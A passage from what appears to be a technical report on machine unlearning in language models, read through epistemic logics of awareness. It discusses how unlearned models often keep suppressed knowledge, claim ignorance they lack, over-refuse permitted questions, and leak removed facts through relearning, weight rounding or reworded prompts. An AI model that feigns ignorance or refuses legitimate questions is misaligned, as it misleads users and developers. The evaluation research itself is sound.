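Awareness bisimulation also fits a third notion, speculative knowledge. An agent speculatively knows a statement if it is true at every world the agent considers possible and at every world, in any model, that looks the same as one of these given what the agent is aware of. Atoms the agent is unaware of can therefore take any value. Suppose p is an atom about salt water, and a boat builder has never thought of salt water. The builder speculatively knows "p or not p", which is true whatever the value of p, but does not speculatively know p, even if the builder knows p implicitly.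 In terms of speculative knowledge alone, being unaware of an atom is the same as knowing nothing about it.

### Why one set of states is not enough

Economists also study unawareness, partly because people sign contracts without foreseeing everything that could go wrong. Many of them hoped to model it without a list of statements, using a standard state-space model, which has a single set of states and treats an event as the set of states in which it happens. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that such a model cannot represent unawareness if unawareness has a few properties that seem hard to deny.

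Their example concerns Sherlock Holmes and Watson. The dog barks if a man breaks in, and the cat howls if a dog breaks in. One night there is silence. Holmes concludes that nobody broke in, but Watson misses the significance of the silence and still considers all three states possible. He does not know that a man broke in. He also does not know that he doesn't know this, because in one of the states he considers possible, the dog barks and he does know. Watson therefore seems unaware of the possibility that a man broke in. But if unawareness means a lack of knowledge at every such level, then in the model Watson is aware that he is unaware of this possibility. A person may suspect that they have overlooked something, but it is odd for them to be aware of exactly what it is.

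The general proof is short. Suppose an agent is unaware of p.

1. The agent is then also unaware of being unaware of p.
2. An agent that is unaware of something does not know that it does not know it. So this agent does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of p.
3. No agent ever knows that it is unaware of a specific event. "The agent does not know that it is unaware of p" is therefore true in every state.
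4. By step 2, the agent fails to know this statement, which is true in every state. But agents in these models normally know everything that is true in every state, so no agent can be unaware of anything.

Relaxing the last assumption does not help much. Dekel and colleagues show that if an agent has to know obvious truths, such as "p implies p", only about things it is aware of, then an agent unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

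Awareness models avoid this problem because they distinguish between statements that are true in the same states. A standard model treats "p or not p" and "q or not q" as a single event because both are true in every state. In an awareness model, the boat builder's list can include one without the other.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004; final version 2006) uses several sets of states, each with its own vocabulary, instead of lists of statements. With the atoms p and q there are four vocabularies (both atoms, only p, only q, and neither), which allow nine descriptions of the world. p is true in three of these, false in three, and absent from three. When p and q are both true, a boat builder who is unaware of p considers only one description possible, the one in which q is true and p does not appear. The proof above no longer works, because a trivial truth about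 p now holds only where the vocabulary includes p. The agent can therefore fail to know it and still know many other things. Within its own vocabulary, the agent has all the abilities of an S5 agent, including knowing what it does not know.

As first published, this model represents only explicit knowledge, so it cannot represent a fact that the agent holds without being aware of it. Belardinelli and Schipper (2023), in *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, add a definition of implicit knowledge and prove that the extended model is equivalent to Fagin and Halpern's models. But logicians have not settled on one notion of implicit knowledge. Kubono (2026), in *On Translating Epistemic Operators in a Logic of Awareness*, finds that the implicit knowledge in models with several vocabularies differs from that in the logic of Kubono and Tojo.

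Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, dispute how much the 1998 theorem rules out. Some states in a model may serve only to represent what the agent considers possible, rather than a situation the modeller wants to describe. They see no reason to require the properties of unawareness to hold at those states. Their three-state model satisfies the properties at the one state that matters, where the agent is unaware of something. But they also prove that partial unawareness is still impossible if an agent who is aware of a statement is always aware of its negation, and an agent who is aware of "p and q" is always aware of p and of q.

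They avoid this problem by separating three meanings of "aware": attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it. They argue that the rule about "p and q" fails for some of these. The difference between the first two meanings matters for language models. In the Holmes story, a police inspector overlooks the fact that a dog did nothing in the night, but understands at once when Holmes mentions it. Someone with no concept of a computer, by contrast, cannot consider whether computer prices are falling, however hard they concentrate.

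### Ignorance from not grasping a topic

Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, count lacking a concept as a form of ignorance. They adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker about William III, who ruled England in the late seventeenth century. William could judge whether England could avoid war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. The statement "England can avoid war with France" is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war with France, and it either can or cannot avoid nuclear war with France", because the added clause is always true. William was not ignorant of whether the first statement was true, but it seems wrong to say the same of the second.

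To represent this, they assign every atom a topic and mark which topics the agent grasps. An agent is ignorant whether φ if at least one of two conditions holds:

- the agent does not grasp the whole topic of φ;
- the agent considers possible both a world where φ is true and one where it is false.

The second condition alone is the usual definition of ignorance. Adding the first condition extends "ignorance" to agents who never consider the question. Some of these agents implicitly know whether φ is true, in Fagin and Halpern's terms, because φ has the same value at every world they consider possible, but they are unaware of it. In these models an agent grasps the same topics in every world, whereas Fagin and Halpern's lists can vary between worlds.

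One kind of ignorance does require understanding the topic. Someone who is wrongly convinced that Tarnol survives salt water must understand what that claim means. Kubyshkina and Petrolo call this disbelieving ignorance. A chatbot that assures a customer that the glue is safe at sea is more like this case than like William.

They add that William could still work out that "q or not q" is true if somebody showed him the formula, but he could not begin the inquiry himself. An unaware language model might similarly answer a question about salt water competently but never raise it unprompted.

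### Three conditions for a language model

A brief search of papers posted since mid-2024 found no application of these logics to language models. The closest match, *AI Awareness* (2025), reviews research on whether models can represent their own limits, other people's intentions and their situation. That is a different sense of "awareness" from having a particular fact in mind. The following use of the logic is therefore an interpretation.

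A model that fails to warn a boat builder about salt water may be ignorant, like the person with the office keys. It may be unaware but still have the knowledge, like the inspector before Holmes spoke. Or it may be unaware and lack the knowledge, so it does not raise the question and could not answer it.

A tester can distinguish them in two steps. The tester first asks for a glue for a hull without mentioning salt water. Then, in a fresh conversation, the tester asks whether salt water harms Tarnol, and asks the same about fresh water, petrol and other liquids so that a model that always answers yes does not pass.

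| Condition | Task that does not mention salt water | Direct question about salt water |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | asks what Tarnol can withstand | no better than guessing |
| Unaware, knowledge intact | leaves the matter out | correct |
| Unaware, knowledge absent | leaves the matter out | no better than guessing |

The task alone cannot distinguish the two unaware models. This is the practical counterpart of the bisimulation result, in which statements about explicit knowledge could not distinguish the two models until the agent became aware of p. The direct question alone cannot distinguish an ignorant model from an unaware one that lacks the fact, because asking it turns unawareness into ignorance. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a doctor who, decades before anyone had heard of AIDS, was unaware of it. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would certainly have known that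 she did not know.

A correct answer to the direct question is good evidence that the model can reach the fact, but not that the fact itself was stored, since the model may have deduced it from other facts about the resin. The fact counts as implicit knowledge either way, because implicit knowledge includes all its logical consequences. But whether it was stored or deduced matters a lot to a developer deciding what to remove next.

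A wrong answer is harder to interpret. In the logic, an agent that implicitly knows p and is aware of p also knows p explicitly, so the logic cannot represent an agent that suppresses a fact it knows and is aware of. A language model that answers wrongly may still hold the fact, as the circuit-broken models did, so testers need a relearning test as well as questions.

In an intermediate case, which resembles Kubono and Tojo's objection, a model might recommend a glue other than Tarnol to every boat owner without mentioning salt water. Its advice may depend on the hidden fact about salt water, or the model may have learned separately that people do not use Tarnol on boats. If the model still gives this advice after losing all its knowledge about salt water, the second explanation is more likely.

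### Where the analogy fails

A logician begins with a list of atoms and decides which of them the agent is aware of, but a neural network has no such list. Nobody can tell from its weights whether "salt water", "brine" and "the sea" belong to one atom or three. Fagin and Halpern's more general lists, which contain whole statements, are somewhat closer to how language models behave. Schipper notes that they allow an agent to be aware of "p and q" but not of "q and p", which could represent people who notice only the first few results of an online search. Such a list could also represent a model that responds to one wording and not another, but someone would have to test every wording to write it.

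As in the logic of forgetting, the agents are idealised. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues assume that agents are fully rational within the limits of their awareness, and *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) makes the same assumption. Adding p to the list therefore produces explicit knowledge at once. A language model may hold both facts about the resin and still fail to combine them when the topic of salt water is raised. That failure would be due to weak reasoning, which Fritz and Lederman would classify as a problem of processing rather than attention, and a more capable model with the same facts might succeed.

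A model's awareness depends on the prompt, which is the most serious difficulty for testing. In the logic, an agent has a definite list of what it is aware of at each world, and only an event can change that list. Each prompt to a language model is such an event. A request for "a glue for a boat" may make the model aware of salt water when "a glue for a wooden frame" does not, even if the customer is building the same hull. Earlier parts of the conversation can have the same effect, so testers have no neutral state in which to measure what the model is aware of.

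The result is also not always a plain yes or no. A model that generates its text partly at random may mention salt water in three out of ten conversations that open with the same request. Schipper defends the assumption that awareness has no degrees, but calling this model aware or unaware leaves out how often it mentions salt water, which is what a boat builder would most want to know. A tester can instead report how often the topic comes up across many differently worded tasks, and compare that with how often the model answers correctly once someone has raised it.

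## Training a model out of particular answers

Unlearning research usually aims for a model that nobody could tell apart from one retrained from scratch without the forget set, which is a different goal from ignorance or unawareness as logicians define them. Retraining is the surest way to get such a model, but a developer would have to repeat weeks or months of computation for every removal. Unlearning methods try to reach the same result with less computation by adjusting the finished model.

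### The retrained model as a standard

*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) defines this goal as a game, much as cryptographers define a secure cipher. An opponent has the training data, the forget set, the original model and the algorithms for training and unlearning. It is then given another model and must guess whether that model was unlearned or retrained. An unlearning method meets the definition if no efficient opponent does noticeably better than chance. The opponent can inspect the model's weights in the strict version of the game, but can only send it inputs and read the outputs in the weaker version.

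A program that classifies each new picture by looking up the most similar pictures in a store meets this standard easily, because deleting a picture leaves exactly the program that would have existed without it. A neural network has no such store. Brimhall and colleagues tested four published methods on image classifiers, and their opponent could tell the unlearned models from the retrained ones every time. They also prove that a method without randomness can succeed only by reproducing the retrained model exactly. Adding enough random noise to hide the forgotten data can satisfy the weaker version of the standard, but the resulting model is no more useful than an untrained one.

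Even a perfect score in this game would not show what kind of forgetting has taken place. A retrained model that never read about Tarnol and salt water might admit that it doesn't know what ruins the glue, wrongly name petrol, or work out the answer from facts about the resin. The unlearned model only has to match whatever the retrained model does. If the retrained model would name petrol, an unlearned model that honestly admits its ignorance can score worse because it is easy to pick out. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) shows that such traces can reveal what a developer removed, even when the removed answer stays hidden.

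Researchers often check only whether a model's outputs look right. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) show in *Erased, but Not Gone* that this can miss differences inside the model. They removed one class of pictures from image classifiers and compared the results with ten classifiers retrained without that class. A classifier treated with a method called SCRUB had 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and 99% on the others, about the same as a retrained classifier. But its internal activity on the forgotten pictures was quite different. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, it scored 0.52 against the ten, while another retrained classifier scored 0.80. Even the original classifier, which had forgotten nothing, scored higher than the SCRUB one, at 0.58.

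Few researchers can retrain a large language model for comparison. Many therefore use TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors. They fine-tune one model on all the authors and a second, the reference, on only those the first should retain. Experiments with WMDP usually have no such reference, so researchers aim for chance accuracy instead.

### Making an answer less likely

The simplest unlearning method reverses ordinary training. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. Training normally reduces the loss

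−log π(y | x)

which is small when the model finds the right answer likely. Gradient ascent changes the weights so as to increase this loss on the forget set. If the model gives "salt water" a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.7, and at one in a million it is about 13.8. Since the loss has no upper limit, the algorithm never runs out of reasons to change the weights, and it can go on until the model no longer writes sensible text. Most versions therefore also train on the retain set in the ordinary way.

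Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, give its loss as

(2/β) log(1 + (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))^β)

where π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This time training reduces the loss. Write r for the ratio of the two probabilities, which starts at 1. Differentiating the loss shows that NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but with its strength multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 1, the push has dropped to about 2% of its initial strength by the time the answer is a hundred times less likely. As β approaches zero the multiplier stays close to 1, which gives plain gradient ascent again.

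Both methods act on the probability of particular answers. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishable Deletion* that this is a poor substitute for removing knowledge, because the loss does not determine where the removed probability goes. A model that stops writing "salt water" may write "brine", "petrol" or a string of symbols. Gu and colleagues saw strings of symbols when they asked an NPO model about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks. The model repeated the same few tokens.

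Gradient ascent is more likely to suppress an answer than to remove the knowledge behind it, because the model can satisfy the training objective by blocking the answer just before output. NPO has done better in some tests, described below. If a developer applies either method too hard, the model may lose most of its other abilities along with the targeted fact.

### Scrambling the model's reading

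Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with the WMDP questions, does not target answers at all. It changes what happens inside the model as it reads a text from the forget set. At each layer, the network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write the loss as a forget part plus a weighted retain part:

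- Forget part: the sum of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of the forget texts.
- Retain part: α times the sum of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over the tokens t of the retain texts.

M(t) is the model's activations at one chosen layer, and M₀(t) is the frozen original's activations at that layer. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far training pushes the activations in that direction, and α balances the forget and retain parts of the loss. The forget part is smallest when every token of a forget text produces the same meaningless activations, and the retain part is smallest when the activations on other text match the original model's.

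After RMU, a sentence about Tarnol reaches the later layers as noise. Those layers may still hold the fact about salt water, but they no longer receive the signal needed to retrieve it. The results of *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which tested variants of RMU, also suggest that the method suppresses knowledge rather than erasing it. Further training on a few texts from the forget set, or on related texts, fully restored the knowledge, while training on unrelated texts did not. Training on biology also restored some of the lost knowledge of cybersecurity. Biology texts don't teach cybersecurity, so the training had probably removed a block that the two subjects shared.

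RMU barely works on some newer models. Atil and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 on a combination of forgetting WMDP knowledge and retaining general ability. RMU raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.28 to 0.40, but raised the scores of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3 by 0.01 at most. Poor tuning may explain part of this, since they also found that the best value of α varied greatly from model to model.

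### Aiming for an "unknown" output

Other methods specify what the model should do instead of answering. The most direct is to fine-tune it to reply "I don't know" to questions from the forget set. This is ordinary training with a new answer, and the loss doesn't penalize the model for retaining the old one. Another method, maximum entropy, trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next word.

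*Distinguishable Deletion* combines removal with refusal. Before a language model chooses its next token, it gives each token v in its vocabulary a raw score z_v, which it then converts into a probability. Yang and colleagues summarise all these scores in one number, borrowed from physics and called the free energy:

E = −T log Σ exp(z_v / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a constant. A few high scores make the energy low, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the model has an answer. Training then raises the energy on the forget set above one threshold and keeps it below another on the retain set:

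- Each forget token adds max(m_u − E, 0)² to the loss.
- Each retain token adds max(E − m_r, 0)² to the loss, along with the usual penalty for predicting the text badly.

Yang and colleagues set the thresholds m_u and m_r by calculating the energy from the original model's scores, using only the lower half of the scores for m_u and the upper half for m_r. When the finished model generates an answer, a separate rule averages the energy of its highest-energy tokens. If the average is above a cut-off halfway between the typical values of m_u and m_r, the rule replaces the answer with a ready-made refusal.

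Subtracting the same amount from every score changes the energy in *Distinguishable Deletion* but leaves all the probabilities as they were. A conference summary of the paper is therefore not quite right to describe the energy as a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of three words, scores of 5, 1 and 1, and T set to 1, the first word has a probability of 96.5% and the energy is about −5. Subtracting 10 from each score raises the energy to about +5, but the first word still has a probability of 96.5%. A model could satisfy the energy part of the loss in this way without forgetting anything.

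The published results suggest that more than this happens. On WMDP, the method cut the accuracy of the model Zephyr-7B from 65% to 26% on biology and from 39% to 27% on cybersecurity. Its MMLU score fell from 59% to 53%, a smaller drop than RMU or NPO caused in the same model. Yang and colleagues report that the forgetting on TOFU held up well against relearning and attempts to trick the model.

This method is more likely than plain refusal training to make the model ignorant, because it also acts on the scores used to choose the answer. However, the model admits ignorance because of the added rule, which anyone running it on their own computer can leave out. The strength of the removal therefore depends on the training alone.

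### Admitting what is gone

To be ignorant in the full sense, a model must recognise the gap in its knowledge. Gu and colleagues call this honest unlearning, which requires the model to lose the target knowledge, acknowledge the loss consistently, and stay useful and honest about everything else. None of the nine methods they tested met all these requirements. One method trains refusals, three disrupt the model's internal activity or its confidence, and five are based on gradient ascent or NPO.

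The refusal-trained model often declined to answer biology questions in open conversation, but it still picked the right option in multiple-choice versions. Gu and colleagues call this masked knowledge, which is suppression as this report uses the term.

The models trained with gradient ascent and NPO very often chose "I don't know" when it was offered as a fifth option, but this apparent honesty did not depend on what the option said. They kept choosing it when Gu and colleagues replaced its text with an irrelevant remark about the weather in California. When the researchers shuffled the order of the options, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant remark 18%, close to the 20% expected by chance. It had learned to avoid the first four positions and did not recognize that it lacked any knowledge.

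RMU and similar methods removed the target knowledge with less damage, but the resulting models rarely answered that they didn't know. When asked about Vioxx, the RMU model made up a description of the drug. To measure how often models admitted ignorance, Gu and colleagues asked each one roughly 1,200 open-ended biology questions. If a model declined to answer, they asked whether it was sure that it didn't know.

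| Model | Declined at first | Declined and stood by it | Chose "I don't know" among five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 8.8% |
| BLUR, a variant of RMU | 8.8% | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Maximum entropy | 3.6% | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 19.3% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 7.2% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 9.2% |

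Gu and colleagues propose a repair called ReVa. They took 20 questions that the RMU model had declined to answer and extracted the pattern of internal activity that went with declining. They then trained the model further with RMU's forget loss, replacing the random direction u with this pattern. The extra training took about six minutes on two graphics processors, while conventional refusal training took three and a half hours.

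ReVa makes models more willing to decline, and more consistent when someone asks again. It did not help with multiple-choice questions, where the repaired models still chose "I don't know" less than 10% of the time. The follow-up question that tests consistency asks for a yes or no, and counts "yes, I'm sure I don't know" as standing by the refusal, so a model with a habit of agreeing would get a perfect score.

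Knowing one's own ignorance requires more than admitting it. In introspective forgetting, an agent's knowledge of its ignorance follows from the ignorance itself. Refusal training and ReVa instead train a model to admit ignorance when a particular topic comes up. A model could do this while still having the knowledge, as the refusal-trained model did.

A model would give better evidence of self-knowledge if it refused only the questions it could no longer answer. A model that has forgotten how Tarnol reacts to salt water, but remembers its colour and price, should decline the question about salt water and answer the others. It should also mention what it doesn't know when that matters, even if nobody asks. Gu and colleagues' questions cannot test this because they all name the subject.

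### What relearning proves

A refusal or a wrong answer can't show whether a model lacks knowledge or the knowledge is only suppressed, so researchers use relearning tests. In a well-designed test, they fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts, then ask about others that the fine-tuning texts don't mention. They also give the same training to a control model that never had the knowledge. If the unlearned model improves on the unmentioned facts and the control does not, the knowledge must have survived in the weights.

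Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, used this design on a sample of 398 publicly available TOFU models, made by other researchers with eight unlearning methods. Before any retraining, they looked for traces of the forgotten authors inside every model. They translated the activity of the middle and later layers into words and checked whether the author's name was among the ten strongest candidates, using only questions where the model's answer did not reveal the author. On their scale, 0 is the level in the reference model, which was never trained on these authors, and 1 is the level before unlearning.

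The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models scored above the reference. Models fine-tuned to say "I don't know" had a median of 1.00, so in the typical one, fine-tuning had suppressed the answers and changed nothing else that this measure could detect. The median was 0.88 for RMU and 0.62 for gradient ascent with a retain set. NPO did much better, with a median of 0.00.

Models with higher scores also needed fewer training steps to recover when Song and colleagues retrained them (a correlation of −0.70). But the score was no better than chance at predicting which facts would return. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning often blocks a route that many facts share, so retraining on a few of them reopens it for the rest. This fits the result in *Beyond Forgetting*, where biology texts brought back knowledge of cybersecurity.

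A method's settings affect the outcome as much as the choice of method does. Song and colleagues compared versions of the same method that a separate test of internal activity had rated as deep or shallow. After retraining, 80% of the unmentioned answers returned in the shallow gradient-ascent models, but only 2.5% in the deep ones. For RMU, the figures were 70% and 0%. These deep models are the best evidence so far that unlearning can produce something close to ignorance. But the result may not carry over to hazardous knowledge, because TOFU models learn the facts about their authors in a short round of fine-tuning, and such facts may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

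Song and colleagues also tried using their measure as a training target. As they increased the penalty for internal traces, the average score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that returned rose from 28% to 39%. The training had apparently made the knowledge harder for the measure to detect without removing it.

Fast recovery is weaker evidence of suppression if the new texts contain the fact itself. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment on a small test model with a suppressed secret. One step of training on the secret brought it back, but the unedited model also needed only two steps to reach the same confidence, so the speed alone is weak evidence. A stronger sign of suppression is that a probe read the secret perfectly from the edited model's internal activity. Fifty steps of training that did not include the secret failed to bring it back, so a failed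 relearning test does not show that the knowledge has gone.

Even the grammar of the new texts can determine whether a model relearns what it forgot. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared harmless texts on the forgotten topic with texts on other topics that had the same sentence structure as the forgotten text. After one run of gradient ascent, the texts on the same topic restored nothing, while those with the same structure restored the forgotten words within a few updates. A tester might fail to revive the Tarnol fact with articles about boats but succeed with product warnings about other glues.

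Recovery is also hard to interpret if unlearning has badly damaged the whole model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that Zephyr-7B scored 26% on a general exam after gradient ascent, close to chance. Relearning raised that score to 55% and accuracy on the forgotten subject by 17 percentage points. Much of the gain on the forgotten subject may have come from the model regaining its ability to take an exam. Three similarly damaged versions of Llama 3.1 recovered almost nothing, but they remained broken, so their low scores do not show that the knowledge was removed. Testers therefore need to measure general ability before and after relearning. The evidence for removal is stronger when a model that otherwise works well still fails to relearn, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did.

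### Knowledge that returns when weights are rounded

Knowledge can also come back without any new training. Developers usually work with 16-bit weights, and many then compress them to 4 bits so that the model needs less memory. Four bits allow only 16 levels, so compression rounds each weight to a nearby level. If unlearning changed a weight by much less than the gap between levels, the old and new values usually round to the same level, and compression undoes the change.

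Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, estimate that this is the normal case. In Llama 3.1, which has about eight billion weights, the smallest gap between levels is about 0.00084. They calculate that an unlearning method that changes all the weights without much harm to the retain set can move each weight by only about 0.000002. They cite a 2025 paper by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues that found compression could bring back up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge.

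Rounding has an advantage over relearning as a test, because it adds no information. If a compressed model can name the liquid that ruins Tarnol and the uncompressed one cannot, the fact must already have been in the uncompressed model's weights.

The remedy that Sadhu and colleagues propose, called MANSU, makes fewer but larger changes:

1. Trace which parts of the network contribute most to the answers on the forget set, and freeze the rest. In Llama 3.1 this leaves about 3% of the weights.
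2. Train these weights to forget, but skip those that matter most for the retain set.
3. Enlarge every remaining change that is smaller than the gap between levels, so that rounding cannot undo it.

They tested it against several other methods on WMDP. These are the results for biology with Llama 3.1:

| Method | WMDP biology, 16-bit | WMDP biology, 4-bit | MMLU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | not tested | 60.3% |
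| Gradient ascent | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| Gradient ascent in three layers | 54.7% | 57.3% | 48.3% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| SimNPO, a simplified NPO | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

Much less knowledge returned here than in the earlier result of 83%. The gradient ascent model regained five points after compression, but it was already scoring at chance on the general exam, so the gain is weak evidence that biology knowledge returned. The NPO model's score fell slightly after compression. The largest rise in the study was 13 points, for SimNPO on cybersecurity questions with a different model, Qwen3-8B. Compression is a risk testers should check for, but it doesn't reverse every removal.

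MANSU's forgetting survived compression for both models and on every set of questions, with little loss of general ability, but it was incomplete. An accuracy of 39% is well above chance, and on Qwen3-8B the compressed model still answered 58% of the biology questions correctly. Sadhu and colleagues repeated the tracing step on the unlearned Llama model and found that the parts that had contributed to the original answers no longer did so in the same way. This is evidence that MANSU did more than block the output, although knowledge that survives in other parts of the network could still support an answer.

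### Harmless knowledge that disappears

The logic of forgetting preserves everything that doesn't depend on p, but unlearning may not, and standard exams can miss the damage. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that a model could no longer answer well after unlearning. They tested RMU on the WMDP biology texts, and three other methods, based on gradient ascent or NPO, on a collection of harmful conversations. Another language model rated the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or meaningless reply.

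The first questions were built from keywords in the forget set, excluding any that could be answered from the forget set. Before unlearning, none of the model's answers received the lowest rating. After unlearning, 46% did with RMU, and between 32% and 75% did with the other methods. The RMU model could not explain coherently how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, even though its MMLU score had fallen only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

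Ko and colleagues then trained another language model to search for questions that would produce bad answers, including questions with no obvious link to the forget set. Of the questions they kept for RMU, 98.7% received the lowest rating. The search selected questions for their failures, and only 75 remained after filtering, so this figure does not mean that the model fails on nearly all ordinary questions. It does show that a developer cannot list in advance everything that unlearning may damage. The keyword questions better indicate how often a user with a legitimate interest in the subject would get bad answers.

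The damage was hard to repair. Ko and colleagues took a model unlearned with a form of gradient ascent and trained it to match the original model's answers to the harmless questions it had failed. Its performance on the keyword questions recovered almost completely, but the share of harmful replies to the forget set's prompts, which unlearning had cut to zero, rose to 90%. A gentler repair kept that share to 10%, but a new search soon found other questions the model could not answer. Ko and colleagues also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and unlearning again from the start. This kept harmful replies at zero, but after three rounds the answers to 92% of the newly found questions still received the lowest rating.

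The first repair was in effect a relearning test. The harmless questions did not contain the harmful material, so most of it had probably been in the weights all along. Training on those questions restored the model's ordinary answers and also made the harmful material available again.

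## Reworded questions and the removal of whole concepts

A forget set contains each fact in particular words, and an unlearning method may remove those words but leave the fact. A prompt about Tarnol can be a direct question ("Which liquid ruins Tarnol?"), a sentence to complete ("Tarnol joints fail in ..."), or a question that reverses the relation ("Which glue does salt water ruin?"). For a logician's idealised agent, all three concern the same atom, so forgetting that atom removes all three answers. A language model predicts a different piece of text each time, and training that changes one prediction may leave the others unchanged.

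### Why other wordings survive

Refusal training may only teach the model to refuse text that looks like a question about Tarnol, so the model may still complete an unfinished sentence about it. Gradient ascent and NPO usually train on running text and make "salt water" less likely after a mention of Tarnol, which affects both the question and the unfinished sentence. But the answer to the reversed question is "Tarnol", and if the forget texts always name the glue first, the training doesn't make that answer less likely after a mention of salt water. A multiple-choice answer may be just the letter B, which the training doesn't make less likely either.

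In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) call this problem form-dependent bias and measure it with a benchmark named ORT. The unlearning targets are 200 famous people whom the models learned about in pretraining. ORT tests knowledge of each person in four forms: a plain question, a sentence to complete, a multiple-choice question, and a question whose answer the model must spell out one character at a time. The multiple-choice questions cover the same facts as the sentences, and the spelling questions cover the same facts as the plain questions. Each differs from its counterpart only in making the model answer in tokens that the unlearning did not target.

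These are the average probabilities that Llama 3 (8B) gave to the right answer. DPO here means training the model to prefer a refusal to its original answer, and ROCR is a method explained below.

| Method | Plain question | Sentence to complete | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 42.5% |
| Refusal training | 19.3% | 51.1% | 67.4% | 34.3% |
| DPO | 23.5% | 56.3% | 68.3% | 37.5% |
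| Gradient ascent | 26.5% | 39.5% | 57.2% | 36.3% |
| NPO | 24.5% | 36.1% | 57.5% | 35.1% |
| ROCR | 13.1% | 31.3% | 54.0% | 30.3% |

Refusal training more than halved the probability on plain questions but lowered multiple-choice accuracy by only four points. Gradient ascent and NPO worked about equally well on questions and sentences, and much less well on the two forms that require unfamiliar tokens. On multiple choice, every model stayed far above the 25% expected by chance, so all of them retained a good deal of the knowledge. The amount is hard to estimate because ORT has no comparison model that never learned about these people, and some of its questions contain details that make the answer easier to guess.

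Refusal training also caused the opposite error. The probability of the right answer fell by 48% on plain questions about people the model was supposed to remember, but by only 5% on multiple-choice questions about them. The model had apparently learned to refuse a type of question regardless of whom it was about.

A drop across several forms can also be misleading. Gradient ascent cut the probability of the right spelled-out answer by 55% in Mistral-7B, far more than in Llama. But it also cut that probability by 42% for the people in the retain set, so most of the apparent forgetting was general damage.

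### Other names and reversed relations

ORT doesn't reverse relations, and it always gives the person's name. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, cover a wider range with four kinds of question. For Tarnol they might look like this:

- Rephrased: "What should nobody let near a Tarnol joint?"
- Subject replaced: the same question about Tarnol under another name, such as its product number.
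- Relation reversed: "Which glue does salt water ruin?"
- One-hop: "Is Tarnol safe in the Dead Sea?", which takes one further fact to answer. Longer chains of facts are a separate problem.

In tests of 15 unlearning methods on three datasets, the unlearned models still recalled paraphrased answers, and their intermediate layers still held the target facts. These results agree with the traces that Song and colleagues found inside TOFU models, and they suggest that many methods block a fact only late in the network, after the model has retrieved it.

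Wang and colleagues propose a method, PERMU, that lowers the scores of all the tokens connected with an answer together. If it works as intended, "brine" and "sea" become less likely along with "salt water". They report that it improves the forgetting of these related questions by up to 41% over other methods, but this is a best case and does not measure how much knowledge is left. The earlier version of the paper, *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025), gives absolute scores for questions about Harry Potter, based on how much the wording of an answer overlaps with the right one, from 0 to 100. With Llama 2 (7B), PERMU scored 72 on the original questions and 70 on the rephrased ones, where the competing method scored 84. PERMU therefore caused little forgetting, though almost all of it carried over to new wordings.

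### Checking the answer before it goes out

A question can also replace the name with a vague description. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, using 400 question-answer pairs about TOFU's fictitious authors. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote five indirect questions without the author's name, exact dates, places or family roles. For example, one original question asks what the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does, while an indirect version asks about the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer gave away the fact.

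| System, based on Llama 3.1 (8B) | Leaks, direct questions | Leaks, indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.3% | 15.6% |
| Reference, never trained on these authors | 23.8% | 3.6% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| NPO | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| RMU | 4.0% | 14.6% |
| Instruction to act ignorant | 58.5% | 22.4% |
| ECO, a filter on incoming questions | 12.8% | 13.9% |
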